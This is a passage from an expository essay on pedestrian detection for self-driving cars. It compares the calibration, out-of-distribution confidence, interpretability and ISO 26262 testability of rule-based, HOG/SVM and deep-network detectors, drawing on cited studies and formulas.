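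For two vision transformers on ImageNet, the paper gives an ECE of 1.0% with 19.4% of images misclassified, and 1.7% with 11.8% misclassified. Comparing these with the 5.48% and 6.28% of 2017 is unreliable because the two teams used different bins and the paper does not make clear whether its figures were measured before or after temperature scaling. After scaling, the 2017 networks were already below 2%. Minderer and colleagues' own comparison is a safer basis, and it found that newer families were better calibrated than older ones both before and after scaling.

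More training data does not seem to be the explanation. The researchers pretrained versions of BiT on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. For one version, the ECE after scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 respectively. They suspect the architecture is responsible, but did not isolate which part of it matters.

Among the BiT networks, more accurate models appeared better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins. With many bins, each holds few images, so chance differences between score and accuracy inflate the measured calibration error, more so for less accurate models. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, compares the studies of 2017 and 2021 and concludes that the literature is not unanimous on calibration.

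Calibration generally got worse when Minderer and colleagues blurred or otherwise damaged the images, though more slowly for transformers and MLP-Mixers. Most networks were slightly overconfident on ordinary images and became more overconfident as the images became less like the training images. A value of *T* chosen on clear days may therefore be too small in fog. One family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, seemed to improve on damaged images, but only because its scores were too low on ordinary ones.

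They also asked which model to choose if one is more accurate and the other better calibrated. In their test, a system could decline to answer, for a fixed penalty, when its confidence was low. The more accurate model had a lower overall penalty in nearly all practical settings. This result may not apply to a car, which has fewer chances to decline because it must respond to whatever is ahead.

### Scores on the road

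All these image tests used single photographs with one correct label each. A detector in a car also has to find the object, and its score may refer to the class, the position of the box, or a mixture of both. Abrecht and colleagues add that an object's score can vary widely over a few nearly identical video frames, which causes problems for trackers and sensor fusion. A detector's scores could vary this way even if its ECE over a whole drive were low.

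Some driving software does not use probabilities. The Ford emergency brake, for example, used a confidence scale from 0 to 5. Such a scale may rank detections correctly, but nobody can use it in the braking formula above without measuring how accurate the detections are at each level.

Abrecht and colleagues wrote in 2024 that deep networks' confidence estimates are typically poorly calibrated. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) also lists overconfidence among the main difficulties of using neural networks. Both statements fit the networks of 2017 but look too general after the results of 2021. To check a particular car, its developers would have to compare confidence scores with outcomes on recorded drives, separately for each kind of weather, and count the missed objects. Running a HOG detector with Platt scaling on the same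 recordings would show whether the concern is *different in degree* for deep networks.

### Far from the training data

Calibration describes averages over familiar kinds of input, so it is little evidence of how a network will score an object unlike anything in its training data. Only a low score would be sensible for such an object.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large class of networks can be badly overconfident on inputs far from their training data. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the activation function *max(0, t)*, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its scores are linear functions of the input.

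Now take any input *x* and multiply it by a growing factor *α*. Because there are only finitely many regions, the path eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, the score for class *k* is

*f<sub>k</sub>(αx) = α (v<sub>k</sub> · x) + a<sub>k</sub>*,

where *v<sub>k</sub>* and *a<sub>k</sub>* are fixed. Unless two classes have identical *v<sub>k</sub>*, the gap between the highest score and the others almost always grows in proportion to *α*, and the probability of the winning class approaches 1. Temperature scaling does not prevent this, since a larger *α* makes up for any fixed *T*.

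A linear classifier with a logistic output behaves in the same way. Its probability is

*1 / (1 + e<sup>−(α w · x + b)</sup>)*,

which approaches 0 or 1 as *α* grows, unless *w · x* happens to be zero. It is simply the case with one region instead of many. The theorem therefore does not identify a weakness that came in with depth.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already compared the two kinds of classifier on 10,000 images of random noise. The classifiers were trained to recognize handwritten digits, and the images contained none, so any probability above 0.5 for a digit counted as an error.

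| Classifier | Errors on noise | Average confidence in these errors |
|---|---|---|
| Linear with softmax output | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Deep network with softmax output | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Deep network, separate output for each digit | 68% | 87.9% |
| Radial basis function network | 0% | No errors |

With the same inputs and the same kind of output, the deep network did clearly worse than the linear classifier. This is the most direct evidence for *different in degree*, but it is limited to digits and one kind of noise. About two thirds of the noise values lay outside the range from black to white, so no camera could have recorded these images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a deep network to make no errors on such noise, although it still made errors on slightly altered noise.

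A radial basis function network scores an input by its distance from stored examples:

*f<sub>k</sub>(x) = Σ c<sub>kl</sub> e<sup>−γ‖x − x<sub>l</sub>‖²</sup>*.

Far from all of them, every term is close to zero and no class stands out, so some older classifiers have the property that ReLU networks lack. But Goodfellow and colleagues point out that these classifiers generalise poorly, and the linear SVM in the HOG detector never had this property, so car engineers did not lose an established remedy by adopting deep learning.

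Real images have a limited range of brightness, so *α* can't grow forever, and Hein and colleagues say that their theorem does not directly apply to such images. HOG features are also limited if the rescaling gives each of the 105 blocks a length of at most 1, because the full vector of 3,780 numbers then has a length of at most √105, or about 10.2. The practical concern is how a classifier handles unfamiliar images within these limits. Hein and colleagues tested a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten categories include neither house numbers nor classrooms. They set the confidence threshold so that 95% of new CIFAR-10 images passed.

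| Test images | Average confidence | Share above threshold | Average confidence after extra training | Share above threshold after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 80.0% | 78.3% | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 67.7% |

The extra training penalised the network for high confidence on noise images altered to provoke it. This did not increase errors on CIFAR-10. It helped greatly with images of house numbers but not with images of classrooms, so an engineer who tested only house numbers would have thought the problem nearly solved.

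### None of the known classes

Softmax creates a separate difficulty because its probabilities always add up to 1. Ferreira and colleagues describe a network trained on street scenes without a class for dogs, and a dog that crosses the road. Suppose its raw scores are −5 for "pedestrian", −8 for "cyclist" and −9 for "car", all of them very low. Softmax depends only on the differences between them, so it gives "pedestrian" a probability of

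*1 / (1 + e<sup>−3</sup> + e<sup>−4</sup>) ≈ 0.94*.

A separate logistic output for each class would give "pedestrian" less than 0.01. Some networks have a background class for unknown objects, but it too depends on its training examples.

Researchers had formalised this problem for SVMs before deep networks became common in cars. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, distinguish *closed-set* tests, in which every class also appears in training, from *open-set* recognition, in which new classes can turn up. They measure the difference as

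*openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (test classes + target classes))*.

If a detector is trained on the four classes it has to recognise and then meets twenty classes in traffic, the openness is *1 − √(8/24)*, or 42%. If it met only those four, the openness would be zero.

A linear SVM's boundary divides the feature space in two, and the label on each side extends without limit. In one illustration, an SVM trained to separate dogs from frogs and birds labels a raccoon as a dog because the raccoon falls on the dog side, however far it is from any dog in the training data. The wide margin that makes SVMs effective helps only between the known classes, not in the empty space beyond them.

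Scheirer and colleagues define *open space risk* as the share of the positively labelled space that lies far from the positive training examples. For a linear SVM, this is most of it. Their alternative, the "1-vs-set machine", adds a second boundary and accepts an object only if

*lower limit ≤ f(x) ≤ upper limit*.

The method then treats an unusually high score as a sign of something unfamiliar. This reduces the risk but does not remove it, because the region between the boundaries is still unlimited in the other directions. Open-set recognition was therefore an unsolved problem for shallow learned detectors and, like miscalibration, is not *new in kind*.

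A car's response to a low confidence score should depend on the cause. If rain has blurred a pedestrian, another sensor or the next frame may supply the right class. If the object is a dog and the network has no class for dogs, Ferreira and colleagues note, the response should not depend on getting a better label. They also warn against treating every unfamiliar input as dangerous, since a network may classify an unfamiliar image correctly and a familiar one wrongly. They would judge a monitor by how many of the network's wrong outputs it catches.

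### What a rule offers instead of a score

The ARGO program calculated symmetry scores for its candidates, but these were not probabilities, and its size limits only accepted or rejected a box. Its developers could have counted how often accepted boxes contained a pedestrian and reported that share with every detection. This would be the constant score from the worked example, which is calibrated on average but cannot show which detections are more likely to be correct.

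A geometric rule can have a stated condition under which it works. Bansal and colleagues' guarantee for their lidar algorithm, for example, applies only to obstacles that meet a minimum height. The algorithm may still detect shorter obstacles, but this is not guaranteed. The condition does not depend on an obstacle's class, so it covers a dog or an electric scooter as well as a pedestrian.

Ferreira and colleagues give a similar example from robotics, where a mobile platform compares its braking distance with the distance to anything its laser has detected. If *v* is the speed and *r* the available deceleration, the platform has to stop when the obstacle is closer than about

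*v² / (2r)*.

A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs 14 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers before the brakes respond. The decision to brake does not use a confidence score.

On a road, the same rule would brake too often. Ferreira and colleagues explain that an emergency braking system may need to stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for a moving vehicle, and a simple laser signal can't distinguish the two. Once engineers add classes to the rules, they also have to decide what to do with objects that fit none of them. Uber's software ignored such objects unless they were directly in the car's path.

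## Explaining a wrong detection: from 3,780 weights to millions

When a detector is confidently wrong, engineers have to find out why, because a safety case must identify the sources of errors and give evidence that engineers have dealt with them. Abrecht and colleagues list incomprehensibility as a safety concern for this reason. How hard it is to explain an error depends on the detector. Suppose a car brakes because its detector mistook a tall postbox with a domed top for a pedestrian.

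### Following the thresholds

If the car runs the ARGO program, an engineer can process the frame again and print the result of every step. The sides of the postbox are strong vertical edges, so its columns score high for symmetry. It has few horizontal edges, so the program subtracts little. The dome matches a head silhouette at one of the three sizes, and the height, width and proportions are within the limits. The posting slot and a notice plate vary the surface just enough to pass the uniformity test.

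This explanation lists every condition and the margin by which the postbox met it. Developers can also use it to see what to change. For example, a stricter uniformity test would reject the postbox, though it might also reject a pedestrian in a plain coat. The printout doesn't show why the limits have their present values, because the developers set them by experiment.

### Reading 3,780 weights

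The HOG detector's window contains 8 × 16 cells with nine edge directions each, which makes 1,152 tallies. Each block of two by two cells starts one cell further along than the last, so 7 blocks fit across the window and 15 fit down it. A block has 4 × 9 = 36 numbers, and

*7 × 15 × 36 = 3,780*.

There are more numbers than tallies because a cell away from the window's border belongs to four blocks, each of which rescales it differently.

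The linear SVM has one weight for each number. Its score splits exactly into a constant and 105 contributions, one per block:

*f(x) = b + Σ w<sub>j</sub> · x<sub>j</sub>*,

where *x<sub>j</sub>* holds the 36 numbers of block *j* and *w<sub>j</sub>* their weights. Say the postbox scores 0.6 and the threshold is zero. If the blocks along the dome contribute 1.1, the detector would have rejected the postbox without them.

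Each weight corresponds to a known position and edge direction, so an engineer can check whether slanting edges at shoulder height count for or against a pedestrian. A single weight means little, though, because overlapping blocks count the same edges. Adding up the contributions over a region is more reliable.

The weights also lead back to the training data. A linear SVM's weight vector is a sum over training windows,

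*w = Σ α<sub>i</sub> y<sub>i</sub> x<sub>i</sub>*,

where *y<sub>i</sub>* is the window's label, +1 or −1, and *α<sub>i</sub>* is zero for every window that lies safely on the correct side of the margin. An engineer can therefore list the training pictures that raised the postbox's score most.

### Reconstructing pictures from HOG features

An exact breakdown of the score is still hard to interpret if nobody can picture what the 3,780 numbers describe. Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2012), in *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection*, developed ways to turn HOG features back into images. An exact inverse doesn't exist, because many images have the same features. Their main method uses two matched sets of about 1,000 small pieces, one set of image patches and one of the corresponding HOG patterns. It approximates the given features *y* with a few HOG pieces and then combines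 the matching image pieces in the same proportions:

*y ≈ Vα*, so *x ≈ Uα*,

where *V* holds the HOG pieces, *U* the image pieces and *α* the proportions.

Vondrick and colleagues applied this reconstruction to the highest-scoring false alarms of a well-known detector that uses HOG features for an object's overall shape and its parts. The errors made no sense in the original photographs, where the detector had reported a car on a lake, chairs on buses and people on cherries. But in the reconstructions, the false alarms looked like cars, chairs and people. They concluded that the features caused these errors, and that more data or a better learning algorithm would probably not remove them.

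An explanation like this helps engineers see where not to spend money. One weakness is that some resemblance was to be expected, because the highest-scoring false alarms are by definition the windows whose features best match the learned weights. The reconstruction method was also trained on ordinary photographs and may add familiar shapes.

Two experiments with paid online volunteers give firmer evidence. In the first, participants looked at reconstructions of 2,000 windows that each contained an object, and chose which of twenty categories the object belonged to. Participants had to pass a training course and a test beforehand, and three people judged each window. Random guessing would be correct 5% of the time.

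| What participants saw | Correct, all categories | Correct, windows showing people |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction from matched pieces | 38.3% | 67.6% |
| Reconstruction by direct search for a matching image | 35.5% | 50.2% |
| Standard diagram of the HOG edges | 19.1% | 30.1% |
| Standard diagram, shown to doctoral students in computer vision | 23.3% | 37.5% |

The categories that people recognised most easily also tended to be those on which HOG detectors did best, with a rank correlation of 0.77.

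In the second experiment, people did the detector's task using the reconstructions. For each of a few categories, Vondrick and colleagues took about 5,000 windows that the detector had ranked highly, about a fifth of them correct. Twenty-five people judged each reconstruction, and their average answer was its score. These scores ranked the windows about as well as the detector did for cars, slightly better for chairs and slightly worse for people. The researchers suspect the result for people was worse because humans readily imagine people in abstract pictures. When participants judged the chair windows from the original photographs instead, they were almost perfect.

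The gap between photographs and reconstructions suggests that HOG discards information that a detector needs, though some of the gap may come from detail lost in the reconstruction. The first experiment is evidence against calling HOG transparent, because even specialists could name the object in fewer than a quarter of the standard diagrams.

### Black boxes before deep networks

Other shallow classifiers were even harder to follow. Bach and colleagues wrote in 2015 that people generally considered both Fisher-vector classifiers and deep networks "black box" predictors. A Fisher vector has 41,216 numbers if it uses 80 numbers per patch and 256 typical kinds of patch. The several non-linear steps between the pixels and the final weighted sum are a bigger obstacle than the vector's size.

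Their heatmaps therefore need a rule for dividing the score among the pixels. The shares should add up to the score, but many rules meet that condition, and Bach and colleagues tried several. To choose one for the Fisher vectors, they disturbed the highest-ranked image regions first and checked how fast the score fell. The rule they chose did best in this test, even though its shares did not add up exactly to the score.

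The heatmaps showed that the horse classifier relied on a copyright tag, and also how the two techniques recognised sheep. The Fisher-vector classifier relied on the texture of the wool, and treated grass as evidence for a sheep and a human face as evidence against one. The deep network relied mainly on the animal's outline. In this comparison, the deep network's explanation was easier to accept.

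### Learned features

Abrecht and colleagues give two reasons why people can't follow how a deep network reaches its output. The network uses features it learned instead of well-understood ones that people designed, and many non-linear steps obscure the connection between the features and the output.

The smallest of the five optical-flow networks that Ranjan and colleagues attacked, SpyNet, has 1.2 million parameters, more than 300 times as many as the HOG detector. The largest, FlowNet2, has 162 million, more than 42,000 times as many. Their comparison lists no parameter counts for the two classical methods.

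Having more weights would, by itself, mostly make a wrong detection more tedious to explain. The score of a linear classifier with 162 million designed features would still split exactly into contributions, which a computer could sort in seconds. A ReLU network's score for a single picture is also a weighted sum, but it is a sum over pixels, and the weights may change for a slightly different frame. In the HOG detector, someone decided before training that a certain number would measure the strength of vertical edges in a certain cell. Nobody assigned meanings to the numbers inside the network, so an engineer can print them all and have a complete record of the calculation, but still not know what most of them mean.

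### What a heatmap can show

A heatmap of the wrong detection would probably highlight the postbox. That would rule out some causes, such as a shadow beside it, but wouldn't show what about the postbox led the network to detect a person. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) note in *Driving the Wrong Way* that heatmaps locate the important part of the input without showing what the model has learned to represent.

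The location a heatmap highlights may also be wrong. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites studies in which many heatmaps stayed the same after researchers randomised the network's weights. Those heatmaps didn't depend on what the network had learned, so they can't explain its errors.

*Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, 2026) tested heatmaps for a current pedestrian detector, YOLOv8s, on 300 correct detections from each of two driving datasets, PIE and JAAD. The main heatmap method hides random parts of the picture 2,000 times and records how the detector responds. The test then blacks out the pixels the heatmap ranks highest, a few at a time. If the heatmap is right, the detector's response falls quickly, so the area under the response curve is small.

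The heatmaps scored worse for confident detections almost entirely because those detections started with a higher response. A curve that starts higher has more area under it even if it falls just as steeply. On PIE, the average area rose from 0.083 for the least confident third of detections to 0.200 for the most confident, a factor of 2.4, while the starting response rose by a factor of 2.2. Across the two datasets, the correlation between area and starting response was between 0.70 and 0.82.

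Florez-Zela still found a difference between the datasets after matching detections by starting response. In the middle three of five groups, the area was 0.034 to 0.048 larger on PIE, which means the heatmaps were less accurate on that dataset. A carmaker that has checked its heatmaps in one city would therefore have to check them again in the next. The study covers only correct detections, and it is still unknown whether heatmaps are better or worse when a detector mistakes a postbox for a pedestrian.

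Written explanations are easier to read but can be less informative. *VISLIX* (2025) includes generated explanations of false car detections. In one case, the detector reported a car on a red double-decker bus. The explanation gives the bus's similarity to a car in shape and colour as the "most possible reason", and adds that occlusion, size and visibility may have contributed. Someone could have written this without any knowledge of the detector. Another explanation contradicts itself by describing a sunny day with dark night-time lighting.

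### End-to-end driving

All these methods need a detection to explain. An end-to-end model is a single trained system that turns camera images into a planned path, and it need not produce a list of objects. If it slows down for the postbox, the record may show only a slower path. Engineers first have to establish whether the model reacted to the postbox, and then whether it reacted as it would to a person.

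After the Tempe crash, investigators could reconstruct the changing classifications because Uber's software assigned each object a class and a predicted path. Motzkus and Bernhard point out that end-to-end learning removes the interfaces between modules that let engineers test each module separately. The 2024 Bosch list covers only perception, and Abrecht and colleagues say that end-to-end systems raise additional challenges.

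Some end-to-end models output a map of occupied space or the expected motion of other road users. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues argue that these outputs show what a model can extract from a scene but give little insight into how it chooses a path.

Both teams looked inside the models with *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations *x* as

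*x ≈ Dz*,

where *z* is a list in which only a limited number of entries are active at a time, and each column of *D* is a direction in the layer. The hope is that each entry of *z* stands for one thing, such as a car ahead. Researchers then look at the scenes that activate an entry most and give it a name.

Motzkus and Bernhard found several entries that respond to a car ahead, and traced their influence on the separate scores that one model gives each possible path. These entries affected the collision scores, as they should, but also the score for obeying traffic lights, probably because a car close in front often means a junction or a red light. An engineer would want to know about this shortcut, which ordinary tests might not reveal. They also found that removing the rear camera's image did not change the entries in another model. They caution that not every entry has a clear meaning.

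Gagvani and colleagues give figures on how far such names can be trusted. Their planner uses one front camera, the car's past motion and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. Groups of entries matched the instruction in 98.3% of scenes, which is less impressive given that the instruction is one of the model's inputs. The instruction and past motion alone accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the entries, and the remaining third involved the image.

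They also edited the images. When they changed a green light to red, the planned path ended in a stop and certain entries changed. If those entries represent a reason to stop, raising them by hand should make the car brake even without a red light. Across edits that added a red light, a stop sign or a pedestrian, the braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with about half for guessing. The correlation between an entry's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. In a linear SVM, raising an input by *δ* always changes the score by *wδ*, where *w* is the input's weight.

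Some driving models also write out their reasoning. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) distinguishes *faithful* explanations, which reflect the computation behind an output, from those that merely seem plausible. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested for faithfulness by inserting false reasoning that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration in the same scene. The planned paths were nearly identical as long as the model had the camera image or the car's past motion, and the paper calls the written reasoning "functionally decorative". According to a survey, *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), this can happen because some designs produce the text and the path from the same visual features, and the path does not depend on the text. Writing out the reasoning first would also be too slow for real-time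 driving.

A rule-based planner doesn't have this problem, because it can record the constraints, safety checks and scores that led to its choice. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) proposes to train driving models on these records, so that the reasoning they learn to write comes from the process that produced the path. The records accurately describe how the rule-based planner chose, but it would still take a test like the one with false reasoning to show whether the trained model's own path depends on what it writes.

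### Only scale and opacity?

The history of these detectors supports the view that deep learning mainly changes the scale and opacity of old problems. Shallow learned detectors already had dataset bias, brittleness and unreliable confidence scores. They were not transparent either, as the specialists' poor results with HOG diagrams and the "black box" description of Fisher vectors show. The number of parameters rises from thousands to tens of thousands to millions with no obvious cutoff, and some tools work on both sides of any cutoff. Bach and colleagues used the same kind of heatmap for both their classifiers, and Vondrick and colleagues designed their reconstruction method to work with any features.

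Even a difference in degree can be large enough to stop engineers from tracing a false detection to its cause. They can trace one to the thresholds in the ARGO program, or to the blocks and training windows in the HOG detector. If they can't do the same for a deep network, it matters little that the ability was lost gradually. Abrecht and colleagues describe the practical result: evaluation shrinks to "mostly statistical tests of a black box". Engineers can use such tests to estimate how often the car will brake for postboxes, but not to find out why. Without knowing the cause, they can't tell whether a fix will work in the next town.

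This reply is right about the typical case but overstated if taken to mean that causal analysis is impossible. FlowNetC has 39 million parameters, yet researchers traced its weakness against patches to its correlation layer. They succeeded because people had designed that layer for a known purpose. Even so, explaining this one kind of failure took a research project, and explaining any given error from a week of test drives would be much harder.

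The example also suggests that the size of the network is not the main obstacle. Intermediate steps with known meanings help explain a detection, and learned features remove most of these steps in small networks as well as large ones. Incomprehensibility is therefore not *new in kind*, but *different in degree* seems justified. The algebra of the HOG detector gives an exact breakdown into meaningful parts, while the best available substitutes for such a breakdown in a deep network are approximate and sometimes wrong. Whether engineers also lose an established remedy depends on which of their methods need intermediate steps with known meanings.

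The remaining objection is that a large hand-written program can be just as baffling. Ranjan and colleagues, for example, describe classical optical-flow methods as needing extensive hand engineering and solving a complex optimisation problem, so there is no short chain of thresholds to follow from the images to a wrong result. The 2007 collision resulted from several rules that each made sense alone, and the reports on the Tempe crash give different accounts of one of the software's main errors.

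Nobody can predict everything a large hand-written program will do. A program with 40 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2<sup>40</sup>, or about a trillion, possible combinations of outcomes, which is too many to review. But a single wrong detection corresponds to just one combination, so an engineer has at most 40 results to check. A programmer wrote each condition for a purpose, though that purpose may be hard to recover if the comments are missing and the programmer has left. By contrast, nobody designed most of the features inside a deep network for a particular purpose.

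## Checking and repairing the software: ISO 26262 methods on three kinds of detector

Part 6 of ISO 26262 lists methods for developing and checking a car's software. Many of them assume that somebody wrote the program for a purpose and that somebody else can read it. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined which of the methods still work when training produces the program.

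### How many methods still apply

Salay and colleagues counted 75 techniques in Part 6 of ISO 26262. The standard recommends each one more or less strongly depending on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. They advised against end-to-end learning and assumed that people design the overall architecture and that training produces only individual components. This left the 34 techniques that apply to components.

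They judged some of these directly usable, mostly because the techniques treat the component as a black box. For example, an engineer can test boundary values without knowing how the software works. Others needed adapting, such as the walk-through, in which people go through the program step by step. About 40% did not apply. For instance, the standard warns against using one variable name for several things, but a trained model has no variable names.

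These are judgements made without trying the techniques. The comparison is between machine learning in general and code in languages such as C or Java, so the judgements apply to a linear SVM as well as a deep network. Salay and colleagues note that the standard has the same bias against functional and logic programming. They want the standard to state the purpose of each technique. For variable names, that purpose is to help people understand the program.

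*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, a follow-up by two of the same researchers, counted 83 methods and examined two obstacles separately: a missing specification and a program that people cannot interpret. Let *R<sub>m</sub>* be 1 if the standard recommends method *m* and 2 if it highly recommends it. Let *C<sub>m</sub>* be 1 if the method still works and 0 if it does not. The usable share is

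*Σ C<sub>m</sub> R<sub>m</sub> / Σ R<sub>m</sub>*,

averaged over the four ASILs. In the table, "verification" means checking the software against its requirements by methods such as review or proof, and "testing" means running it.

| Obstacle | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the program | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the program | 26% | 97% |

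Pedestrian detection has no complete specification, whatever the technique, so about half the methods in both groups can't be used even on the hand-written ARGO program. A deep network has both obstacles, so at most 26% of the verification methods can be used on it. Much of the loss therefore predates deep learning. However, these percentages count methods and give little indication of how much evidence each one provides.

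### Code review

A reviewer of Uber's 2018 software could have found the rule that discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its class changed. But comparing code with design would not have revealed the problem with MIT's 2007 speed threshold, because the code did what its designers intended and they had a good reason for the value. Reviewing hand-written rules gives no evidence about safety when the error lies in an assumption that the reviewers share.

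In the HOG detector, reviewers can read the code that calculates the features, but the decision depends on 3,780 trained weights. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* points out that people can spot bad logic in a pedestrian classifier even without a specification, because everyone is an expert at recognising pedestrians. A reviewer might notice that edges in one corner of the window count heavily in favour of a pedestrian. It would be much harder to judge whether the weights together give the right answer in an unusual scene.

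Reviewers can check the code that trains and runs a deep network. That code gives no evidence about what the network treats as a pedestrian, because the same code could run a network that recognises birds, and nobody can read what counts as a pedestrian from the weights. *Remedy lost* fits here, because reviewers can check the decision logic of a rule-based program and, with some effort, of a linear SVM.

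### Requirements tracing

ISO 26262 requires engineers to trace each part of the software to a requirement, and from there to a hazard. They can easily trace ARGO's height limit to a requirement not to report objects that are the wrong size for a person. They can trace a weight in the HOG detector to the training windows that determined it, which explains where the weight came from but not which requirement it meets. They can't usefully trace most weights in a deep network to either training examples or a requirement.

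Engineers can instead trace requirements to the training data. If a requirement mentions wheelchair users, they can show that the training images include some. They can't conclude from this that the detector has learned to recognise wheelchair users, whether it is an SVM or a deep network.

Some requirements don't need a full definition of a pedestrian. Salay and colleagues suggest that software can filter out false detections by requiring pedestrians to be less than 9 feet (2.7 metres) tall. ARGO's size limits did much the same. Engineers can add such a filter after any detector and trace it in full, but it would not remove a postbox mistaken for a pedestrian.

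The 2018 follow-up also proposes that developers show that every feature is causally related to the output. Average image brightness would not be acceptable as a feature in a pedestrian detector, even if it correlated with pedestrians in the data. The designers of HOG could argue that a person's outline produces certain edges, but the developers of a deep network would first have to find out what its features are.

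### Structural coverage

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have run. Of the three versions in ISO 26262, statement coverage counts the statements that ran at least once, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision. The third, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), also requires tests to show that each condition can change the decision on its own. Suppose ARGO accepts a box only if its height, width and proportions are all within limits. Four tests are enough for MC/DC, one with a box that meets all three conditions and three with boxes that each fail a different condition.

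Engineers can use code coverage to find rules that no test has run. If no test of Uber's software had included an object whose class changed, coverage would have shown that the code that discarded the object's history never ran. But coverage can't reveal a missing rule, because there is no code to mark as unexecuted. Uber's software, for example, had no goal for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

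Full structural coverage gives almost no useful evidence about a linear SVM. For every window, the classifier multiplies, adds and compares the result with a threshold, so one window with a pedestrian and one without are enough to run every statement and both branches. This problem therefore arose with the HOG detector, before deep networks. Detectors made of decision trees are an exception, because a tree has real branches, and the 2018 follow-up finds that branch coverage and MC/DC apply to them directly.

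Testing a neural network neuron by neuron, an example Spanfelner and colleagues gave in 2012, has the same weakness. Full code coverage would show only that each neuron behaves as a neuron should. Likewise, a module test can show that the program uses ARGO's size limits correctly, but not that the limits are right.

### Neuron coverage and faults

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a substitute for deep networks. *Neuron coverage* is

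*(neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test) / (all neurons)*.

A standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. A linear SVM is in effect a single neuron, so one clear picture of a pedestrian would cover it completely. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists more than a dozen refinements to neuron coverage that researchers have since proposed.

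Higher coverage does not reliably indicate a more robust network or a better test set. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found a weak negative correlation (−0.16 to −0.29) between neuron coverage and one measure of robustness, and no significant correlation with another. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) tried a version of MC/DC adapted to neurons on 200 test sets of 1,000 images each. Sets with a larger share of adversarial examples tended to have lower coverage by this measure, with a correlation of −0.54.

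Adversarial examples are a questionable yardstick, because most errors on the road don't come from an attacker. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, therefore used natural images, with four datasets and five networks. They grouped similar misclassified images, counted each group as one fault, and found no correlation between coverage and faults.

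The variety of the test images was a better guide. If each row of a matrix *V* holds the features of one image, their measure of variety is

*det(V V<sup>T</sup>)*,

the squared volume that the rows span. It falls towards zero when two images are nearly alike. The features come from a separate network, not the one under test, so engineers could use the same measure to choose test images for a HOG detector.

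Aghababaeyan and colleagues also explain why the analogy with code fails. Testers of ordinary software assume that inputs that run the same code will either all work or all fail. The HOG detector runs the same code on every window and still classifies some of them wrongly.

*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports the opposite result, that tests failed more often when they covered more "critical pathways" through a network. However, because it aims to locate faults, it counts only pathways that the method has already identified as critical. This seems closer to diagnosing a known problem than to measuring whether a test set is complete.

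Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object to judging coverage by the number of faults a test set finds. For ordinary software as well as neural networks, a test set containing only edge cases may reveal many faults but leave normal behaviour untested. They still expect a coverage measure to have some basic properties, which NLC, a leading recent measure, lacks.

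For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its output. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. To prevent such drops, NLC's designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images changed it by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so engineers can't use it to decide when they have tested enough.

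Neuron coverage has not done for deep networks what code coverage does for hand-written rules. The HOG detector, which is learned but not deep, had no working coverage measure either, so the problem comes more from learning than from depth.

### Unit tests

A unit test runs one component and compares its output with the required output. A programmer can calculate the correct output of a Sobel filter for any image, and can test the code for HOG features or a network layer in the same way. None of the three detectors can be tested this way at the step that decides whether something is a pedestrian, because the correct answers come from images that people have labelled rather than from a formula.

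Trained detectors usually get some of these test pictures wrong. According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, ISO 26262 treats every failed software test as serious at every ASIL, because programmers can eliminate errors on inputs they know about. A very low error rate would be acceptable only for hardware, which can fail at random. The ARGO program would not pass such a test either, since no size limits separate every pedestrian from every postbox. Its programmers could make it pass by adding a special rule for each failed picture, but that would be memorising the test.

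A detector can also pass a test for the wrong reason, like the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag. The 2018 follow-up proposes that engineers analyse why each test passed or failed. This analysis is easiest for hand-written rules and hardest for a deep network, whose individual errors are hard to explain for the same reasons.

### Near and distant pedestrians

Developers usually summarise such tests in an average score, and one of the concerns Abrecht and colleagues list is the use of averages that don't account for safety. For example, a street may have ten pedestrians, two of them within the car's stopping distance. A detector that misses those two has the same 20% miss rate as one that misses two people far beyond the stopping distance, but only the first is likely to cause a collision.

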